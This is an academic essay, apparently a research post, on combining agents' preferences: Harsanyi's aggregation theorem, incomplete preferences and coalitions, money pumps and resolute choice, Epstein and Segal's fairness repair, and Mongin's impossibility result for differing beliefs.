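Two other criticisms concern the theory itself. Economists have shown that whatever a group achieves when its members act strategically, it could also achieve with an incentive-compatible procedure, which carries out their strategies for them and so gives them no reason to lie. One commenter concluded that describing coalitions as such procedures is empty. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but the same result also limits what a group can do, because if no incentive-compatible procedure reaches the highest weighted sum, no procedure does. Another commenter worried about safety, because conflict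 between parts of a mind is hard to predict, which would make it hard to show that an AI built this way will keep its goals.

### Keeping independence and giving up completeness

A coalition without a utility function doesn't have to violate independence. Suppose it compares two lotteries only by which members prefer each one. Because the members satisfy independence, mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change any member's preference, so the coalition satisfies independence too. It will usually fail completeness or transitivity instead.

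The standard model of incomplete preferences gives an agent a set of utility functions. The agent considers one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's result to such agents. Under the Pareto principle and a technical condition, every utility function in the coalition's set is a weighted sum of members' utilities. If the members themselves have complete preferences, the coalition in effect has a set of weightings of its members instead of Harsanyi's single weighting.

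For example, on scales from 0 to 1, Ann's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0 and 0.7, and Ben's are 0, 1 and 0.5. If Ann's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted sums are w for x, 1 − w for y and 0.5 + 0.2w for z.

| Ann's possible weights | The coalition's preferences |
|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | z is best, and x and y are equally good |
| Everything from 0.45 to 0.6 | z is best, and x and y are unranked |
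| Everything from 0 to 1 | x, y and z are all unranked |

In the last row, the coalition acts only on unanimous preferences. It still prefers z to a fair coin toss between x and y, because z is better for Ann and equally good for Ben. The middle row is a compromise in which members who disagree slightly about the right weights can still agree on z.

Such a coalition may toss a coin between x and y if z is unavailable, but it never prefers the toss to both. If the toss is at least as good as x under every weighting, then y is also at least as good as x, and so at least as good as the toss. Giving up completeness therefore permits the toss but doesn't justify preferring it, so Machina's mother, who does prefer it, still violates independence.

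The Pareto principle lets a coalition be decisive where every member hesitates, as Kurata and Nakamura (2026) point out in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. If all members are torn between the same two utility functions, the coalition could adopt one and ignore the other. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a second principle, requiring that if no member considers A at least as good as B, the coalition doesn't either. Under mild conditions, for every way of picking one utility function from each member, the coalition's set of utility functions must then contain some weighted sum of those picked.

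Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, ask what independence implies without the other three axioms. Their answer uses groups of utility functions, which they interpret as groups of an agent's "selves". An agent that satisfies independence acts as if it had a list of such groups, and considers p at least as good as q unless some group unanimously prefers q. Different lists produce different kinds of coalition:

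- If Ann and Ben are separate one-person groups, each has a veto. The coalition is transitive but incomplete.
- If Ann and Ben form a single group, p counts as at least as good as q whenever either of them thinks so. The coalition is complete, but its indifference isn't transitive. It can be indifferent between x and y, and between y and a slightly improved x, yet prefer the improved x to x.
- If there are three members and every pair is a group, the result is majority rule. It is complete, but it can go round in circles, as Condorcet showed.

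Hara and colleagues prove that, given continuity, completeness requires any two groups to share a member, and transitivity lets every group have just one. With both, only a single utility function remains. They also show that if the coalition is complete and continuous and its strict preferences never form a cycle, some member belongs to every group. No group can then unanimously oppose that member's favourite outcome, so it is at least as good as any lottery, and these coalitions don't need to randomise either.

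How complete a coalition's preferences are depends on whether its members can agree on exchange rates between their utilities. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, use the rule, also stated in *Coalition preferences with independent prospects*, that if two separate groups have the same preference between two options, the combined group has it too. They show that if every individual and every pair has complete preferences, then, apart from degenerate cases, every larger group also has complete preferences and maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For example, if Ann and Ben agree on weights of 2 to 1, and Ben and Carla agree on 3 to 1, the weights for Ann, Ben and Carla are 6, 3 and 1. So if a large group's preferences remain incomplete, it is usually because some pairs within it can't agree on an exchange rate.

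### Do committees have a reason to become maximisers?

John Wentworth defends coalitions with incomplete preferences in the forum post *Why Subagents?* with the example of an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on its pizza. If it has only pepperoni it won't swap for mushrooms, and if it has only mushrooms it won't swap for pepperoni. No utility function over toppings describes this, because it would have to rate the two equally, and an indifferent agent would swap either way for a small payment. But the agent never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto any change.

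Wentworth argues that a coalition with enough members, each holding a veto, can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. His main real-world example is financial markets. A market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, who will never agree to redistribute it for nothing. Wentworth suspects that human minds work in a similar way. His argument leaves out uncertainty, and he calls extending it to cover uncertainty an open problem.

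Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that uncertainty gives such a committee a reason to commit itself to behaving more like an expected utility maximiser. Suppose the committee is about to receive one of two offers, with equal chances. The first would raise the pepperoni member's utility by 3 and lower the mushroom member's by 1, and the second would do the reverse. If each member has a veto, the committee will reject either offer and each member will get 0. If the members commit in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of 1, so both will vote for the commitment. The committee then acts as if it maximised an equally weighted sum of its members' utilities. Mennen's argument for choosing a rule before the decisions come up has the same form.

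Critics replied that an agent can lack a preference without containing members who could strike a deal. It may choose arbitrarily between options it can't rank. One critic also cited a theorem that an agent with incomplete preferences can always avoid plans it considers worse than another available plan, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences. In the example, a committee that compares whole policies already prefers accepting both offers to rejecting both. But it must still carry out that policy when one member would like to use the veto, which philosophers call resolute choice.

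Both sides are partly right. A policy that can't be improved for everyone maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, so a committee that plans well will look like an expected utility maximiser across the decisions it has foreseen. But it need not use the same weights for decisions it hasn't foreseen. The pressure to become a maximiser is therefore strongest when members agree on what is likely to happen and can make binding commitments, and weakest in the unpredictable situations that concern Ngo.

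The forum post *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* argues that the reverse can also happen, with a group maximising expected utility while its individual members do not. Suppose two traders pool their money and want to maximise the expected logarithm of the total. They can't communicate, so both follow the same rule, but their luck is independent. A gamble that either triples a trader's money or leaves an eighth of it scores −0.022 if both take it, and keeping the money scores 0. If each trader tosses a coin to choose between the two, the score is 0.024, because often only one of them gambles while the other keeps a reserve. Each trader should therefore prefer the coin toss to either option alone. An observer who studied only one trader would see a violation of independence and might wrongly call it a mistake.

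### When every part gains from being combined

A coalition is more likely to last if every member is better off inside it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when this is possible for sub-agents within a neural network. They represent each sub-agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a language model might produce. A sub-agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Similarly, developers train language models to raise the log-probability of the training text.

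Lee and colleagues combine sub-agents using logarithmic pooling, which raises each one's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and rescales them to add up to 1. A sub-agent gains if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

With only two possible outcomes, two members with different distributions can't both gain. Suppose Ann gives outcome A a higher probability than Ben does. The combined probability lies between theirs, so Ann avoids a loss only if she gives A at most 1/2, and Ben only if he gives it at least 1/2. Both conditions can't hold, because Ann's probability is higher than Ben's.

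With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose Ann gives Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and Ben gives them 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19. With equal weights, the combined distribution is about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because Cardiff, which they both like, becomes more likely, while Bangkok and Amsterdam, which one or the other strongly dislikes, are both unlikely.

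If we average the two distributions, we get 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and each member's expected utility falls to −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, so their result counts against random ballots when members vote without negotiating first.

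Under logarithmic pooling, some groups also have no way to make every member better off, whatever positive weights they use. Even if a member gains from joining a larger group, the sub-agents that make up that member may lose.

The theorems don't show that a neural network contains such sub-agents, and they give only limited support to the idea of a coalition without a utility function. Logarithmic pooling adds up the members' utilities with fixed weights and then turns the total back into probabilities, so the combined agent does have a single utility function, the weighted sum. The gains also depend on how members would act alone. Under her own distribution, Ann goes to Cardiff only 80% of the time. If she could maximise her expected utility alone, she would go every time and get −0.22, and no coalition could give her more.

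## Can an agent that breaks independence be exploited?

Harsanyi's comparison of a combined agent to a trustee still needs evidence that violating independence does harm. The usual evidence is a money pump, a series of trades that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) adds that the agent must know in advance which trades it will face, because losing money to someone who knows more need not be irrational.

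### Paying twice for the same house

Alice and Bob rank their options by the product of their expected utilities. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer Atlanta as the fallback when Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California. Suppose they have already reserved a house in Boston as their fallback. A broker will swap a Boston reservation for an Atlanta one, or the reverse, for a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.01.

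1. Before the employer decides, the Boston fallback scores 0.30 × 0.92 = 0.276. The Atlanta fallback scores 0.35 × 0.83 = 0.291 even after the fee, so they pay to switch.

2. The employer turns Bob down. The couple now compare the two cities again and ignore California. Atlanta scores 0.59 × 0.19 = 0.112, and Boston scores 0.28 × 0.58 = 0.162 after a second fee. They pay to switch back.

The couple have now paid twice for the house they started with. If Bob had got the job, they would have paid once for a fallback they didn't need. Either way, both are worse off than if they had ignored the broker. A couple who maximised the sum of their utilities would have refused the first trade, because Boston is the better fallback by that measure both before and after the news.

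### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, proved that this problem is general. He considered rules that tell an agent what to do in every possible decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. If the rule depends only on which consequences the agent can reach, and gives the same choices in each later part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem, the agent's preferences must satisfy independence. If small changes in the odds also never make an acceptable choice suddenly unacceptable, the agent must maximise expected utility.

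Later authors divide the premises slightly differently. In the version that Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss, there are three:

- Reduction: the agent ranks plans only by the lotteries they produce.
- Looking forward: each choice depends only on what can still happen. (Decision theorists call this "consequentialism", but it is not the ethical doctrine of that name.)
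- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.

To see how independence follows, suppose an agent prefers A to B. With probability p it will get to choose between them, and otherwise it will get C. When the choice comes, C is no longer possible, so a forward-looking agent picks A. Dynamic consistency means that picking A must also have been its best plan at the start. By reduction, that plan is equivalent to A mixed with C, and the alternative is equivalent to B mixed with C in the same proportion. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture to the second, as independence requires.

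An agent that violates independence must give up at least one of the three premises. The couple who dealt with the broker gave up dynamic consistency, and nobody recommends their way of choosing. Defenders of the weighted sum keep all three premises. Most defenders of fair rules give up the premise of looking forward, although some agents can give up reduction instead.

### Planning around one's future choices

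A couple with foresight would not pay the broker. They know they will want Boston if Bob doesn't get the job, so an Atlanta fallback is no use to them. In this approach, called sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what it will do later and treats that prediction as a fixed constraint. The agent never departs from its plan, but it may have to choose a plan it ranks below another, so it gives up reduction.

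Gustafsson shows that money pumps can exploit even sophisticated choosers, which *On The Independence Axiom* describes as immune. Suppose the couple start with the Atlanta fallback and know that they can exchange it for Boston for free if the offer doesn't come. They foresee that they would accept the exchange, so their Atlanta fallback is effectively a Boston fallback and scores 0.276. Someone now offers to cancel the exchange for a fee that costs each of them 0.02. With the fee, the Atlanta plan scores 0.34 × 0.82 = 0.279, so they pay. But they could have had the same plan for free by turning down the exchange.

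This trap works even though the couple know every offer in advance and correctly predict their own choices. The dealing ends as soon as they pay, so Gustafsson doesn't have to assume anything about how they would behave after an irrational choice.

For the same reason, the couple would pay to sign a lease before hearing from the employer rather than after. Bradley and Stefánsson note that critics count this aversion to information as another sign of irrationality. An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information before a choice, as long as the information has no effect beyond informing that choice.

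### Keeping to the plan

The couple could avoid both traps by choosing Atlanta as the fallback and then going there. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent picks the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out without comparing the remaining options again along the way. The drawback is that it sometimes takes an action that looks worse than another when judged only by what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom* regards this as no stranger than keeping any other commitment that has become burdensome.

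Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a reason for keeping to the plan that doesn't require willpower. Risks that people have already borne can still matter, even if they came to nothing. If the older child wins the present and the younger one demands another toss, the mother can answer that both children have had their chance. Giving them that chance was her reason for tossing the coin, so she has no desire to toss again that she would need to resist.

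*Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) applies Machina's idea to a simple game. A random device offers a whole pie to one of two players, with equal chances. One of the players can reject the result, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the pie goes to the other player. If the player who can reject considers only the result, they see an unfair division and have nothing to lose by rejecting it. If they also count their earlier chance of winning, they can accept the result as fair.

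Garrabrant calls his own version of this reply "updateless". When Bob fails to get the job, Alice and Bob learn that they won't live in California, but they still follow the policy that looked best before the news, when California was still possible. If someone offers to move them to Boston for a penny, they refuse, because they are content to go to Atlanta.

Garrabrant extends this to a couple who never discussed a fallback. Bob has accepted the job, and the money for it disappears overnight. The couple then ask what they would have planned if they had considered this possibility, and go to Atlanta. This protects them in situations they did not foresee, but it requires them to follow an agreement that nobody made, and Bob could fairly object that he never accepted it.

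Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice stops looking plausible once its defenders explain how it works. He considers several explanations:

- The couple go to Atlanta although they would rather go to Boston. They then act against a preference that is supposed to reflect everything they care about.
- Making the plan changes what they prefer. In that case they escape the pump only by abandoning the preferences that he set out to criticise.
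- The plan makes them unable to choose Boston. Planning doesn't normally remove an ability, and if the couple can really bind themselves, this is an extra option that the original problem did not include. It might also be expensive.
- They care about keeping to their plan for its own sake. Gustafsson asks why a past decision should matter when the reasons for it no longer apply, and compares a concern with lost opportunities to a concern with sunk costs.

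These objections are hard to answer for a person with nobody else to consider, but they are less convincing for a couple. Going to Atlanta was what Alice got in return for accepting a large chance of California, which suited Bob much better. The employer's refusal doesn't cancel Bob's side of that bargain, and his promise can still give him a reason to act for Alice's sake even though it no longer benefits him.

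Gustafsson's third point applies to groups with full force, however. Members who make a bargain may still be unable to enforce it.

### The loser wants another toss

In the broker's pump, the move to Atlanta helps Alice and hurts Bob, and the move back does the opposite. The product rule favors Alice before the news and Bob after it, and both pay for each move. If Alice and Bob each had a veto, neither move would happen.

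This holds more generally when members agree about the probabilities. Suppose the combined agent starts with an efficient plan, meaning one that can't be improved for one member without hurting another. Later, some news arrives that makes both members prefer to depart from the plan. They could have written that change into the plan at the start and raised both their expected utilities, which contradicts the assumption that the plan was efficient. So as long as nothing unforeseen happens, any change that some members push for would hurt others.

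*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) recounts Hammond's 1983 objection that after one coin toss, another would always seem fairer. In Diamond's example, if the first toss favours Ann, giving her the good has a product of 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing again has a product of 1/4. The same is true after every later toss. If each toss uses up a tenth of the remaining good, only about 35% is left after ten tosses. An agent that ignores past tosses can therefore waste the whole good even without an exploiter.

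Ben gains half a unit of expected utility from a second toss, and Ann loses half a unit. Whether the first result stands depends largely on who controls the good. If Ann receives it as soon as the coin lands, she can refuse to toss again. If the agent still holds it and needs Ben's consent to hand it over, Ben can demand a new bargain. The agent may also favour one of them. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* includes, among Harsanyi's objections, the point that a planner who finds it easier to let a coin decide doesn't have to follow the coin.

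Trautmann and Wakker expect reversals to be common. Before a draw, people see all the possible results and tend to judge the procedure, but afterwards they see only the actual result and tend to judge that. Separate experiments had found both tendencies when they wrote, but no study had directly tested whether the same people reverse their judgements. They suggest that organisations can help. A firm can't divide an attractive project between two employees, but a contract can keep both in the team when the project goes to one, as long as each expects to do well over time.

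A binding agreement should still allow changes that everyone wants. Suppose Bob discovers, after losing the job, that he can transfer utility to Alice one for one. If they move to Boston and he transfers 0.35, Alice gets 0.65 and Bob gets 0.25, which is better for both than the 0.6 and 0.2 they would get in Atlanta under the original plan.

### Epstein and Segal's repair

Epstein and Segal give an example in which reopening a fair plan hurts everyone. Two people need a medical treatment that only one can have, and they have two units of money to share. For either person, the treatment is worth 10, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society ranks options by the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 7.

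Suppose society allocates the treatment first and then reconsiders how to divide the money:

| Division of the money | Winner | Loser | Product after the toss | Each expects before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 12 | 2 | 24 | 7 |
| Both units to the loser | 10 | 3 | 30 | 6.5 |

If society applies the product rule again after the toss, it gives both units to the loser. The loser gains 1 and the winner loses 2. Each person is equally likely to win, so always doing this leaves both with an expected 6.5 instead of 7. Society can foresee its later choice but can't prevent it. The plain sum gives each person one unit of money both before and after the toss, because that makes the total 14 rather than 13.

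This is better evidence of harm than a money pump because it requires only that society make one fair decision after another, with no clever trader or unusual sequence of offers.

Epstein and Segal propose that society change its rule as events unfold. After the toss, it should still score each option as part of the original lottery, including the result that didn't happen. Had the coin landed the other way, the present winner would have had 2 and the present loser 12. We can add these numbers to what each person gets now:

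- With one unit each, the winner has 12 + 2 = 14 and the loser has 2 + 12 = 14, and the product is 196.
- With both units to the loser, the winner has 10 + 2 = 12 and the loser has 3 + 12 = 15, and the product is 180.

Society therefore keeps to the plan, in effect giving less weight to a person who would have done well if the coin had landed differently. Epstein and Segal show that the updated rule is still a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, so it satisfies the same axioms as the original. They also argue that a decision-maker who keeps overturning its own lotteries would probably lose all credibility.

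The repair works, but the agent's choices no longer depend only on what can still happen, so Gustafsson's objections apply. The agent also needs a time from which to start counting past lotteries. If it starts before the first toss, it accepts the result, but if it starts afterwards, it wants to toss again. Epstein and Segal don't specify the starting time or the initial weights. Once somebody has chosen them, the history of past lotteries determines all later weights.

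The agent is harder to check because it needs a history. Someone who sees it favour Ann today can't tell whether it is biased or whether Ben had a fair chance yesterday. If a weighted-sum agent favours Ann, an outsider who knows its weights can verify the decision without knowing what might have happened. A society that adopts Epstein and Segal's rule should therefore keep public records of its lotteries.

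### Choosing what looks worse in every case

Some violations of independence remain troubling even if the agent can keep to its plans. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer lottery A to lottery B if, for every outcome, A is at least as likely as B to give a result the agent ranks at least that high, and for some outcome, A is more likely to do so.

Alice and Bob rank a job in California well above one in Atlanta, so they violate this principle when they prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta to a guaranteed job in California. Resolute choice doesn't help, because they make a single decision and have no later temptation to resist. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, accept that Epstein and Segal's proposal can deal with dynamic inconsistency, but regard dominance as the more serious problem.

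Obeying dominance also has a drawback, because an agent that dislikes unequal results may then have to overrule its members, as with Janet and John's gamble. Fleurbaey and colleagues say that anyone more egalitarian than Harsanyi must choose between irrationality and paternalism.

Defenders of fair lotteries reply that these comparisons leave out the value of people's chances. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that an agent may reasonably care about those chances as well as about what people receive. In Diamond's case, the toss is better if a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to express this by giving up dominance or by including the chances in the description of outcomes.

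Fleurbaey and colleagues explore the second option by letting the value of a person's situation depend on what could have happened to that person. The dominance principle then allows a preference for fair lotteries. But many people also want decisions about one group not to depend on the well-being of unaffected people, including those who died long ago. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that with this requirement, we again have to choose between priority for the worst-off and respect for people's own preferences about risk.

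Fleurbaey has also questioned whether the chances are worth anything. Suppose a device that selects Ann or Ben already has the winner's name written on it. If we can read the name, using the device is the same as giving the good to that person, and an impartial agent shouldn't care who it is. Making the name illegible shouldn't change this. A coin is such a device, because the way someone throws it determines how it lands. In Fleurbaey's view, the toss only gives both people the illusion that they can win.

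This is a good argument against valuing uncertainty for its own sake, but it is weaker against valuing an impartial procedure, as Fleurbaey partly concedes. He agrees that the toss is better if Ann would otherwise get the good because she is related to the king's butler. If an earlier toss had selected her, he thinks the two options would plausibly be equivalent. So he too considers how Ann was chosen, which is the kind of information Epstein and Segal's rule needs.

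An appeal to impartial procedures is less help to Alice and Bob, who aren't choosing between two nearly equal claims.

### Can the members bind themselves?

The couple's original problem, with an 80% chance of the job, shows how much depends on commitment:

| How the couple choose | Fallback they end up with | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, re-evaluated without foresight, with the broker's fees | Boston | 0.288 | 0.908 |
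| Product, with foresight but no way to commit | Boston | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Product, paying 0.02 each to commit | Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Product, keeping to the plan at no cost | Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Plain sum | Boston | 0.30 | 0.92 |

If the couple have foresight but can't commit themselves, the product rule gives them the same outcome as the plain sum. Alice gains from the product rule only if Bob will actually go to Atlanta when the job falls through. If he can refuse, the couple give up independence without gaining anything.

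Once Bob knows that he didn't get the job, he loses 0.4 units of utility by going to Atlanta instead of Boston. He will therefore go only if he would lose more by refusing, for example because of a contract, his reputation or his concern for Alice. In Diamond's example, the agent can solve the problem by handing over the good immediately. For software, the answer depends on whether the members can inspect the combined agent and prevent later changes to it. Ngo and his critics also disagreed about this when discussing merging.

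The members must also be willing to accept the commitment. This should be easy in the medical example, because before the toss both people expect 7 with a binding plan and 6.5 without one. Bob has less reason to agree to the Atlanta plan, which lowers his expected utility by 0.08 to raise Alice's by 0.06. He might still accept it if Alice would otherwise refuse to move to California, but she would have to get his commitment before the employer replies.

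## Does the weighted sum survive differences in belief and patience?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members assign the same probabilities to events. In practice, members often disagree about the facts, and some are more patient than others. When they differ in these ways, a combined agent that respects unanimity can still satisfy the independence axiom, but it cannot keep the relative weights on its members' utilities fixed across all times and situations.

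### Mongin's impossibility theorem

When nobody supplies the probabilities, economists usually rely on a theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In this theory, an agent ranks prospects, each of which specifies a result for every possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, the agent acts as if it assigned each state a probability and maximised expected utility. The theory's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle: if two prospects have the same result in some states, changing that shared result doesn't affect which prospect the agent ranks higher.

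In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down in this setting. For two members, Mongin and Pivato state the result roughly as follows:

Suppose Ann, Ben and the combined agent all satisfy Savage's axioms, the combined agent respects the Pareto principle, and Ann and Ben agree about at least one pair of prospects. Then if Ann and Ben have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities.

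Suppose Ann gives a wet summer a probability of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.4. By an argument like Harsanyi's, the Pareto principle requires the combined agent to use a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, each calculated using their own probabilities. With equal weights, an extra unit of utility for Ann in a wet summer adds 0.6 to the sum and a unit for Ben adds 0.4, so the agent weights their utilities 3 to 2. In a dry summer the ratio is 2 to 3. But Savage's axioms require the agent to use the same utility function for results whatever the weather, so the ratio must be the same in both cases. The ratios can be equal only if Ann and Ben have the same beliefs or one of them has no weight. The problem also disappears if they have the same utility function, because there is then nothing to trade off.

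This weighted sum of expectations satisfies independence. It adds up a separate contribution from each state, so it satisfies the sure-thing principle and never prefers mixing. But it violates state independence, which requires the agent to value results in the same way in every state. Mongin explored dropping this requirement but argued against doing so, because the agent's choices would no longer reveal its beliefs. An agent that cares more about what happens in wet summers behaves just like one that thinks wet summers are likely. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to check what the agent believes, but less to members who only care what it does.

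### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin and Pivato think the Pareto principle deserves much of the blame. In their example, two people can accept a venture or keep what they have, which is worth 0 to both:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Ben's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Ann's utility from the venture | 20 | −10 | 8 |
| Ben's utility from the venture | −10 | 20 | 8 |

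Both value the venture at 8, so by the Pareto principle the combined agent should accept it. But Ann likes the venture because she expects state 1, where she wins and Ben loses, and Ben likes it because he expects the opposite. They agree on the venture only because their disagreement about the facts offsets their disagreement about which result is better. Mongin called this spurious unanimity.

The venture might still be a good idea here, because the utilities add up to 10 in either state. If the losses were 25 instead of 10, Ann and Ben would each still expect a gain of 2, but the total would be −5 in either state.

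Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn. For each, winning is worth 1, losing (which is fatal) is worth −5, and calling off the duel is worth 0. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer to fight, although their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to approve the duel, not that society should forbid it.

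### Why weaker axioms don't help

Dropping Savage's sure-thing principle instead doesn't solve the problem if the combined agent still respects statewise dominance, which requires it to prefer a prospect whose result is better in every state. The sure-thing principle is an obvious axiom to drop, since many people violate it and several theories of cautious choice do without it.

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, study a large family of such theories. In one of them, an agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each prospect by its lowest expected utility. If members' tastes are diverse enough, a combined agent of this kind can't respect the Pareto principle unless it follows a single member or everyone is neutral about uncertainty. This is true even if all the members consider the same set of probabilities.

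A variation on one of their examples shows why. Suppose Ann, Ben and the combined agent know nothing about which of two states is true, and all judge prospects by the worst case. Outcome x is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, y is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and z is worth 0 to both. A bet gives x in state 1 and y in state 2. Ann and Ben each value the bet at 0, because each might get nothing. Both prefer a lottery with known chances of 10% for x, 10% for y and 80% for z, which each values at 0.1. But if the combined agent gives them equal weight, x and y are each worth 1/2 to it. It then values the bet at 1/2 in either state and the lottery at only 0.1, so it prefers the bet even though Ann and Ben both prefer the lottery.

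Gajdos and colleagues point out that the agent could respect unanimity by adding up the members' own valuations of each prospect. But it would then value the bet at 0 even though each possible result is worth 1/2 to it, which would violate dominance.

Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, extends the result to a wider class of theories, which require independence only for lotteries with known probabilities. If the combined agent also respects dominance and a strong form of the Pareto principle, all members must maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs. The combined agent then maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum. Allowing the combined agent's utilities to depend on the state helps only if the members maximise expected utility. Zuber notes that defenders of equal chances, such as Diamond, or Epstein and Segal, avoid this result by giving up dominance.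 Someone who relaxes Savage's axioms only to accommodate disagreement would have to give up dominance too.

### Respecting only agreement about the odds

Gilboa and colleagues keep Savage's axioms and weaken the Pareto principle instead. They call a prospect a lottery only if all members agree on the probability of each result. Their weaker principle requires the combined agent to be indifferent between two lotteries when every member is. They prove that the principle holds if and only if the agent's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs.

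The conclusion about beliefs is surprising, because the principle applies only where members agree about the odds. The proof starts with an event that every member considers 50% likely. They are all indifferent between a bet that yields x if the event happens and y otherwise, and the reverse bet. If the combined agent preferred x to y and thought the event more than 50% likely, it would prefer the first bet, violating the principle. So the agent must also consider the event 50% likely, and Gilboa and colleagues derive the rest of its beliefs from this.

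If each duellist is 85% confident of winning, an agent that averages their beliefs and utilities gives each man an even chance and values the duel at −2. It therefore opposes the duel, although both men want to fight.

Averaging can go badly wrong when members have different evidence. In a counterexample by Mongin and Pivato, Ann and Ben start with the same probabilities for three states. Ann then learns privately that state 3 is false, and Ben learns that state 1 is false:

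| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting probabilities | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann's new probabilities | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ben's new probabilities | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Anyone who knew what both had learned would be certain of state 2, but the average gives it only 4%. Suppose one prospect gives both people 100 units of utility except in state 2, and another gives them 100 only in state 2. Ann and Ben both think the first prospect has a 96% chance of yielding utility, so they agree about the odds and prefer it. The restricted principle then favours the first prospect, even though what they have learned between them makes it certain to yield nothing. Ann and Ben even have the same utilities here, so the agent can't detect the problem from their preferences and probabilities alone and needs to know their reasons.

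Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds that averaging probabilities conflicts with updating them on new information. In his version of the duel, the gentlemen's average probabilities for three states are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first gentleman wins only in the first state. Everyone then learns that the third state is false. If the agent updates the average probabilities in the standard way, by scaling up the two that remain, it gives the first state 0.83 and comes to favour the duel. If it instead averages the gentlemen's updated probabilities, it gives the first state 0.72 and still opposes the duel. The agent's decision therefore depends on whether it averages before or after the news, and it may abandon its plans when it learns something new.

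Dietrich proves that a combined agent can avoid this only if its probabilities are a *geometric* average of its members' probabilities, while its utilities remain a weighted sum. The theorem assumes that small changes in members' preferences never cause jumps in the combined agent's preferences, and it applies the Pareto principle only when members agree about every probability. Geometric averaging is the logarithmic pooling that Lee and colleagues used to combine sub-agents. It also solves Mongin and Pivato's example, since multiplying Ann's probabilities by Ben's leaves only state 2. The solution is this neat only because Ann and Ben have each ruled out a state completely.

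An agent that follows Dietrich's rule satisfies independence, and at any time it has one set of beliefs and one utility function. But it will still overrule the duellists, at least before the news, and both would rather create an agent that lets them bet on their beliefs.

### Letting the members bet

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who choose a policy for a machine that will act for both. They have different utility functions and different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes but remains unpersuaded. Critch characterises the Pareto optimal policies. For each of them there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after any observations o, the machine chooses the action that maximises

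w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ | o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ | o).

If the first party is Ann, P₁(o) is the probability she gave in advance to the observations o, given the machine's actions. E₁(U₁ | o) is her expected utility after those observations, by her own beliefs. The machine therefore multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has seen.

Since the machine can pick between policies at random, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities at the start. Ann's expected utility at the start is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by the probability she gives each possibility. Her utility therefore has a weight of w₁ × P₁(o) in the part of the policy that deals with o.

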